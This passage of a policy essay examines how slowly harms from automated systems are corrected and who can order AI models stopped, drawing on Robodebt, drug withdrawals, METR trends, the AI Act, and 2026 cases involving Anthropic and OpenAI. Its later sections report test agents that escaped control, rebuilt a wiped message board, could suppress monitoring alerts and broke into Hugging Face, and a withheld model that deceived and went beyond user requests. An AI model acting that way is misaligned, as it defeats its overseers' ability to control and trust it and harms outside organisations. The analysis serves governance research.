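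Several authorities working at once probably put more pressure on X than one could have, and Indonesia and Malaysia didn't have to wait for slower countries. But a national block protects people only from images that users in that country make or see, so someone in London could still use Grok to make a fake nude image of a woman in Jakarta.

### Corrections that took years

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering supposed overpayments of welfare. From July 2015 the government compared the earnings people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records, often by spreading the annual figure evenly over the year. A student might earn A$26,000 in six months of work, then claim benefits for six months with no income. Averaging gives A$1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights, so the student appears to have hidden earnings while on benefits. Anyone who disputed a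 debt had to prove that it was wrong.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging in this way didn't comply with the law. The scheme went ahead and became largely automated in 2016. People were complaining in large numbers by December 2016, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who reviews complaints about government, opened an investigation in January 2017.

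The Ombudsman's report in April 2017 recommended clearer letters and better support. It didn't say that averaging was unlawful, and it accepted that the debts were accurate on the information the department had. Ministers could then use it to defend the scheme. The royal commission found that officials had misled the Ombudsman. Tribunal members overturned individual debts from 2017, but the department changed those decisions one at a time and didn't appeal to a level where a ruling would have been public.

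The government stopped raising debts solely by averaging in November 2019, when it was about to lose a test case in the Federal Court. Refunds began in July 2020. The court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. Detection was slow, and the time from the first wave of complaints to the decision to stop was twice as long.

In the Netherlands, almost all of the delay came between report and decision. In 2014 the tax authority suspected fraud at a childminding agency in Eindhoven and stopped the childcare benefits of more than 200 families who used it. The parents noticed when the money stopped, and they objected. The authority treated many of them as fraudsters and demanded that they repay large sums.

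In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, advised that it had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents. The National Ombudsman's report *Geen powerplay maar fair play* (2017) reached a similar conclusion that August. Unlike the Australian review, it identified the injustice, but most of the parents still waited another two years. Until October 2019, the country's highest administrative court also upheld a strict rule under which parents could lose a whole year's benefit over a small missing payment. The government agreed to compensate the Eindhoven families in November 2019, after an outside committee recommended it, and began paying them about a month later.

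The wider scandal involved tens of thousands of parents, and the cabinet resigned over it in January 2021. From 2013, the tax authority had also used a self-learning model to choose which benefit claims its staff should check. But a human fraud team opened the Eindhoven case, and people made most of the decisions that prolonged it, so a perfect model wouldn't have given those parents their money back.

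### Why some corrections are faster

Correction helped by a visible event can come sooner. Cruise's accident was on video, and people could see Grok's images and GPT-4o's flattery. Robodebt's victims each received a private letter, so the public could see the pattern only after thousands of complaints, though the department could have found it in its own records.

The DMV could also restrict Waymo's permit without proving in court that another of its cars would hurt someone, and Waymo has to show that its cars are fit to return. In the benefit scandals, the agency that caused the harm was also the first to judge complaints about it.

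The last interval is shorter when the operator can change the software remotely, as the GPT-4o case shows. But neither difficulty changing the software nor doubt about who ran it explains the slow cases. Everyone knew the Australian government ran Robodebt, and it could have stopped averaging in 2017 almost as easily as it did in 2019. All six cases had an operator that everyone could name, so they can't show how much longer correction takes without one. Correcting a model that thousands of people have downloaded would be much harder.

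The cases differ most strikingly in whether anyone believed the victims. Appeals do little to reveal a system's errors if the people reading them assume the system is right. OpenAI had no reason to suspect that users who complained about flattery were lying. Robodebt and the Dutch tax authority accused people of taking money they weren't entitled to, so a protest could look like an excuse. Michigan's benefits agency made the same kind of accusation and took about two years to stop its automatic fraud decisions.

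The financial cost of correction also matters. OpenAI could return to a version of ChatGPT that people already liked, but ministers had counted on Robodebt to save more than A$1 billion. Admitting the error meant finding that money elsewhere and repaying what the scheme had already collected. With only six cases and several possible explanations, nobody can work out how much each explanation contributed.

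### What withdrawn medicines add

Six chosen cases can't give a fair average either. They are well known partly because they were unusually fast or bad, and all of them were eventually corrected, at least in part. A harm that nobody has noticed has no end date and doesn't appear in the table. A fair average would need a list of AI harms that included them whether or not anyone had corrected them or written about them.

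Igho Onakpoya, Carl Heneghan and Jeffrey Aronson searched systematically for drugs that companies or regulators had withdrawn because of adverse reactions. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (2016) covers withdrawals between 1953 and 2013. The median time from the first reported adverse reaction to the first withdrawal was six years. The middle half of the drugs took between one and 15 years, and the interval didn't consistently shorten over the decades.

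*Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs to which deaths have been attributed* (2015) covers more urgent cases. Of its 95 drugs, 47 per cent stayed on the market for more than two years after the first report of a death. At least 16 were still on sale in some countries after others had withdrawn them.

These figures leave out both the time before anyone reported a reaction and the drugs that should have been withdrawn but never were, so they probably understate the delay. But some of the waiting was reasonable, because one report can't prove that a drug caused a death, and patients may need a medicine that is dangerous to a few. Anecdotal reports are still worth collecting, since they supported 72 per cent of the withdrawals in the larger study.

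Withdrawals in one country also often failed to spread to others. Only 43 of the 462 products were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 were withdrawn in just one country. AI regulators have less experience of sharing warnings than drug regulators, who have had decades to learn. But a developer that runs its own model can withdraw it from every country at once, while a drug company cannot do the same with pills people already have at home.

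### Two clocks

These delays can be compared with the pace of AI development. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the time horizons of AI models are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It doesn't measure how long a model can run unattended, and when models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

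METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays experienced professionals to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has a model try each task six times and fits a curve that relates success to the length of the task. The curve can be written as:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here p(t) is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model has a one in three chance of succeeding at a four-hour task. After 3.6 months of the current trend, h would be four hours and that chance would rise to one half.

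The best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks. The growth trend is more reliable than this figure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too high or too low. An error of that size would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. It would not change the doubling time, because it would multiply every horizon by the same amount. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which has not been tested, the doubling time could be wrong as well.

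METR's tasks mostly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have clear instructions and answers that a computer can mark, and METR warns that models do worse on messier work. The trend is also irrelevant to some harms. Robodebt's arithmetic hardly changed in four years, and a better language model would have made no difference to the people accused under it.

Delay matters most for findings about frontier models. An audit that appears a year after its tests describes a model whose successors may handle tasks ten times as long. The corrections to GPT-4o, Cruise and Grok each took much less than one doubling time for task length, and well under the fraud equation's limit of 5.2 months. The median for medicines, six years, is 20 doubling times. The trend may not last that long, but a regulator working at the pace of drug withdrawals would be studying models that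 most people had stopped using. Evaluating a model also takes METR at least one to two weeks, and it doesn't evaluate every model.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The Act became law in June 2024, and its duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) gives the new dates from the official text. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts.

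| Stage of the AI Act | Date | Months since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 21 April 2021 | 0 |
| Adoption | 13 June 2024 | 38 |
| Original date for most high-risk duties | 2 August 2026 | 63 |
| New date for high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 | 79 |
| New date for high-risk products | 2 August 2028 | 87 |

The EU took 38 months to write the law and will take nearly 42 to put its main high-risk duties into effect. The Commission argued for postponing those duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The argument had some force, since companies can hardly comply with standards that don't exist. But the EU proposed and passed the postponement in less than eight months, which suggests that its institutions can move quickly when the change is simple and industry wants it.

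At METR's current rate, there would be 22 doublings in 79 months. The original proposal came 19 months before ChatGPT and had no rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them during negotiations. The comparison is a little unfair to the Act, because a law has to cover thousands of systems and only has to be set up once. After that, a regulator may be able to correct a particular product quickly, as the DMV did. Some parts of the Act also took effect earlier, including its bans on certain uses in February 2025. But the high-risk duties do not yet apply when hiring software wrongly rejects someone in 2026.

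### Publishing the delay

Regulators seldom publish how long they take to respond, which is one reason cases like these have to be pieced together from court records, inquiries and news reports. Liu proposes that regulators measure their response times. His proposal is about robots that use AI and their effects on work, but most of it would suit other AI systems.

Reporting latency is the time until an effect becomes reliably visible to the authorities. Institutional response time runs from a verified signal to a substantive response, which means the authority changes an enforceable duty, opens a formal review, or provides money or other help. A public statement or an early consultation doesn't count. Liu would also measure how long help takes to reach the people affected, and what share of the systems in use the reports cover. Coverage matters because a regulator can respond quickly to every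 report it receives even when those reports cover few of the systems in use.

He gives the example of a warehouse operator that reports the working hours of its robots and staff. A review might begin automatically if robot hours rose by more than 20 per cent in a year while staff hours on the same tasks fell by more than 10 per cent. He chose these numbers for illustration and hasn't tested them.

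The definitions would need tightening before they could be used to detect another case like Robodebt. If response time is measured only from when officials verify a signal, a department that dismisses every complaint would record no delay. It would be better to measure from the date of the first complaint that later proved correct. The measurement can also end too soon. Ofcom opened its investigation of X within about three weeks of the first images, which would count as a substantive response, but opening an investigation doesn't remove any images. Recording the time from decision to effect separately would show whether anything had changed for the people in the images.

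Average response times could hide the longest delays. If a regulator closes nine cases in ten days each and leaves a tenth open for three years, its median response time is ten days. Also publishing the number and age of open cases would reveal the tenth. Liu expects some organisations to game the figures and wants outsiders to verify them. California could start with fairly little extra work by adding these times to the annual summary of AI incidents that its officials must produce from 2027.

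A developer could measure the last interval before anyone gets hurt. A timed drill would show how many hours the company needs to withdraw a model from every customer, including those who have built it into their own products. Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI laboratories to state publicly whether they have ever used their power to stop a system, or tested that power while independent observers watched.

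## Who can order a correction?

When OpenAI staff traced suspicious activity to the agents' message board in June 2026, they could have stopped the tests but let them continue. Hugging Face couldn't switch off agents it was unable to identify, and SB 53 wouldn't have let California officials halt the tests even if they had received a report.

A report leads to a correction only if it reaches someone who has the power to order one, knows enough to choose the right one, and is willing to act. Arnold and Llerena warn that if reports stay with a state agency that has limited authority, society bears the burden of reporting but gets little of the benefit.

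A regulator that knows about a problem and has the power to act may still hold back. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, which expressed concerns about the bank Credit Suisse for years. It used many of its powers but never the most severe, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. FINMA said afterwards that its powers also needed strengthening.

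### The powers that exist

Several bodies can already put pressure on a frontier developer, but few of them have stop authority over its systems.

| Power | Who can use it on a frontier developer? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | State attorneys general, through the courts | The model can keep running |
| Lawsuit | State attorneys general and injured parties | A binding order may take months or years |
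| Recall or withdrawal | The European Commission, under the AI Act | It can't retrieve downloaded copies |
| Withdrawal of a permit | Nobody in the US, because frontier models don't need one | There is nothing to withdraw |
| Export controls | The US Commerce Department | Congress designed them for foreign access, not safety |
| Decision to hold back | The developer | It depends on the developer's own judgement |

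Withdrawing a permit worked quickly against Cruise and Waymo because a robotaxi company needs the state's permission to operate. Frontier developers need no such permission. In June, the White House explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing in an executive order on advanced AI, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). But within weeks the same administration forced a developer to withdraw two models.

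### The June withdrawal

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department, citing national security, that ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

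The order followed a private tip. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown officials a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House.

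The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Sacks said it could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence. It said the technique it reviewed had found a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

Outside testing had not prompted the order. Before releasing Fable, Anthropic had worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations, which together with its own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. None found a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of tasks. Anthropic had warned that narrower jailbreaks were probably unavoidable, so the dispute was about how much risk justified a withdrawal. No law had set that standard.

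The order worked very quickly as a stop, but it was far too broad for a problem with one model's safeguards. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the order cut off security teams in allied countries. Rozenshtein adds that barring foreign employees could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

The department eased the order on 26 June by letting a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5, according to Tech Policy Press. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the risk that the technology might be diverted to the wrong people, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

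Lawyers disagree about whether export law allowed any of this. The government probably relied on a rule that treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US as an export. Rozenshtein finds this plausible, though he doubts that using a model remotely counts as an export. The House of Representatives had thought it necessary to pass a bill in January to cover remote access. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, export law has to be stretched to apply here.

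### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it wouldn't, after The Wall Street Journal broke the story. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and would go beyond what a user had asked without checking first (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, adds that it had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised tasks and whether it reported what it had done.

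The information came from OpenAI's own tests, and no authority had to intervene. This is the strongest argument for leaving the decision to developers, because they see the results first, understand them best, and can act before customers are exposed. OpenAI had made similar decisions before that set back its own work. The Next Web reported that in August the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold after that.

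But OpenAI also chose the tests and set the pass mark, and another developer could release a model with the same results. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so holding back the earlier model delayed its product line by only a month or so. The case is weak evidence of what a company would do if a safety problem threatened a year's revenue.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, almost four months after the company disclosed it. California's SB 53 has its own civil penalties, but state officials had already decided that the breach fell below the law's reporting threshold. Bonta relied instead on older, general laws. He alleges unfair business practices, including misleading the public about safety, and a public nuisance, which is interference with rights that a community shares.

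Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders to end the alleged practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the unfair competition law. There are two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both of them, the penalty would be:

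80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

That is a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court could reach a much larger sum by counting each misled customer, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than either sum.

The public first heard about the breach because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. Bonta then opened an investigation and issued a subpoena on 30 September. According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during tests more than 80 times, although it had made only 27 of these incidents public. If that is right, investigators with the power to demand answers learned of more than 50 incidents that OpenAI had not voluntarily disclosed to the public.

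OpenAI disputes this account. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), a company spokesperson said the state appears to be singling out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published. In its complaint, California uses OpenAI's own publications against it, including the company's October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. Developers might conclude that they should publish less, which is a good reason to make disclosure compulsory.

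No mandatory incident report or audit prompted any of these three actions. The closest equivalent was the outside investigation that OpenAI had requested. Its count of about 700 attacking agents also appears in the state's complaint. Formal channels for frontier AI are still new, but in 2026 the people with power to act mostly learned what they needed in other ways.

### What California and OpenAI want to change

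Two days after the lawsuit, the Governor of California released recommendations that would let the state directly order an immediate shutdown of AI models in an emergency. Developers would have to prepare verified procedures for shutting down their models. The state would also set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, and require wider incident reporting and independent testing during training as well as before release.

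The state's Government Operations Agency wrote the recommendations with advice from four outside experts, including the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

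The state would also gain a feedforward control, the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Self-improvement will be difficult to define in law. If the law covers only work without human input, a company could have one engineer approve each step and claim to be exempt. Officials might do better to limit something they can measure, such as the computing power a company uses for automated research.

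On 21 August, OpenAI became the first major AI laboratory to ask for a stronger SB 53. It wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development. The proposed definition would have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, but perhaps not the agents' earlier use of a message board, because the board was inside OpenAI's own systems.

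The request surprised people who remembered OpenAI's earlier lobbying. The company had opposed California's first, stricter bill and didn't support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, argues that costly requirements could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. OpenAI had told Newsom a year earlier that young companies often can't absorb such costs. That motive would fit Stigler's theory of regulation, but the objection has limited force as long as SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Kimura also accepts that the protections may be necessary.

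OpenAI's amendments would improve the information officials receive without giving anyone the power to stop a model. But the company's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has called for a national law with mandatory safety standards and a way to pause development.

### Who can say no

Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop belong to different parties, with nothing connecting them. Their first proposal is to assign a named person to every consequential decision. Before the company acts, a record would show who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. The company would later add what happened.

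An outside supervisor would read the full record, and the public would see a summary. Only the supervisor would know who had objected, so junior employees could object without risking their careers. Decisions would include much more than releases. At OpenAI, letting the tests continue in June could have counted as a decision, and whoever made it would have had to answer any warning in writing. A later review would judge the decision on what was known at the time, because punishing every bad outcome would encourage people to choose whatever was easiest to defend.

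AI agents would need a similar record, because an agent can keep following an instruction after the person who gave it has changed jobs. Each agent would have an owner, a stated purpose, limited permissions and an expiry date. The paper cites a survey in which 82 per cent of organisations had found unapproved agents running. A vendor of control tools commissioned the survey, so the figure is rough, but a company can't stop agents it doesn't know about.

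The supervisor would be a team inside each laboratory with the same access as an employee, independent funding, and authority to halt any action on a short published list. These actions might include starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set level of capability, or letting agents work outside an isolated test system. A concern would go to a named senior manager, then the board, then an independent body, with a deadline at each step. The person with authority to halt an action would not report to the chief executive. METR's team at Anthropic has employee-level access but no authority to halt anything.

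The third proposal is to publish two figures for a system, its building time and its checking time. Building time would run from the start of training until the system was ready for release. The supervisor would time both, and an independent body would define in advance what a complete review must include, so that a laboratory couldn't shorten the review by asking fewer questions.

Suppose a laboratory builds a new generation every four months and a review takes six. In two years it builds six generations, but one review team can finish at most four reviews. A second team could clear the backlog, but each review would still end two months after the next generation was ready. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the unresolved findings that pass from one generation to the next "review debt". They treat the comparison between build time and review time as a warning, not a measure of safety, because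 a review's length doesn't show its quality. Each laboratory would also state in advance which checks it must finish before taking the next step.

For now, the paper proposes only that laboratories publish this information, which any of them could do alone. Outsiders would gain the power to order a stop later, first through a contract that takes effect once enough laboratories have signed it, and eventually through law. But a laboratory could withdraw from the contract when a stop would lose it years of work, which is when the contract matters most.

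The paper's proposals haven't been tested on a frontier developer. The paper draws on fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to bank supervision, and acknowledges that many have failed and that none proves its proposals would work. Three of its authors also develop tools for the kind of decision review it recommends. The proposals are still useful for finding gaps, because if a company can't name the person who could stop a training run, it probably has nobody who would stop one.

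### Could a government misuse the power?

The June withdrawal is an obvious reason to distrust a government that has the power to stop AI models. In February, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop contract terms that barred their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, recounts this dispute and calls the June order the mandatory approval system that the White House had just disclaimed. Just Security reports that it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic. The secretary of defense publicly celebrated the order.

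This doesn't prove a political motive. The warning reportedly came from one of Anthropic's own investors, and the government lifted the order within three weeks. But the letter gave no details of the concern, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the order was a sincere mistake or a punishment.

Abolishing the power wouldn't solve the problem, because a government without a proper procedure can still improvise with an unsuitable law. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. Its chief executive had called for outside assessment and protection against political favouritism days before the letter arrived. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the voluntary federal framework has in effect become licensing.

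A high burden of proof is one protection against political abuse. In October Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, under which the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A court would be much harder to use for a political vendetta than an unexplained letter. But going to court takes time, and some dangers may be impossible to prove until they have done damage.

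A simple calculation shows the trade-off. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, H the cost of leaving a dangerous model running, and C the cost of stopping a safe one. On average, stopping the model is better when:

pH > (1 − p)C

If leaving a dangerous model running would do nine times as much harm as stopping a safe one, officials should stop the model whenever the probability that it is dangerous is above 10 per cent. If a court requires them to show that danger is more likely than not, they must wait until that probability passes 50 per cent. For a catastrophe, the harm from leaving the model running could be thousands of times the harm from stopping a safe one, and a sensible threshold would be far below 10 per cent.

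The harm a stop causes also depends on how long it lasts. Three days without a model would inconvenience most customers, while a permanent ban could ruin a company. Weaker evidence can therefore justify a short stop if officials use the time to find out more. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a brief emergency stop that only an independent body could extend, with a fast appeal and published reasons for every override. They also propose reviewing decisions not to act, which might have helped with Credit Suisse. A law could combine this with Anthropic's approach by allowing a short stop on limited evidence and requiring court approval for a long one.

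### Beyond the reach of an order

California has unusual influence over frontier AI because OpenAI and Anthropic are based there. A state order can also have effects elsewhere, as when Waymo stopped its freeway rides nationwide. But California can't command a laboratory in China, and a company could move its training to another state or country. Congress could also override state law, as the bill Anthropic circulated would have done in part.

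OpenAI proposes that states adopt compatible rules until these become a national standard. Rosenbacke and colleagues would rely more on financial pressure. Investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers could refuse to deal with any laboratory that lacked outside supervision, wherever it was. That requires many businesses to turn down a product they want. The federal government can act more widely, and in June it withdrew Anthropic's models from users around the world. Other governments had no say in that decision, and they would have had no comparable power to withdraw the models if Washington hadn't wanted to.

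No government can recall a model that people have downloaded, so the decision that matters comes before publication. A regulator could order a website to remove the file or forbid cloud companies to run it, but existing copies would still work on private computers. Lehane says that open models, many of them Chinese, are only months behind the most advanced closed ones. If so, stopping the release of a dangerous ability may give society some months to prepare, for instance by repairing vulnerable software, but it won't permanently prevent people from getting that ability.

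A developer can switch off a model it uses only internally, but officials may not know the model exists. Arnold and Llerena expect these models to be more capable than public ones, often with fewer safeguards. The attack on Hugging Face came from agents that OpenAI was still testing, so a ban on release wouldn't have prevented it. California's proposed powers would reach further because they cover training and development, but only if someone inside the company reports the danger or an outside team is there to see it.

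An order is also effective only if the developer's controls work. OpenAI wiped the agents' first message board, and the agents built another within days. If agents can also disable the monitoring, a company may sincerely but wrongly tell a regulator that it has stopped them.
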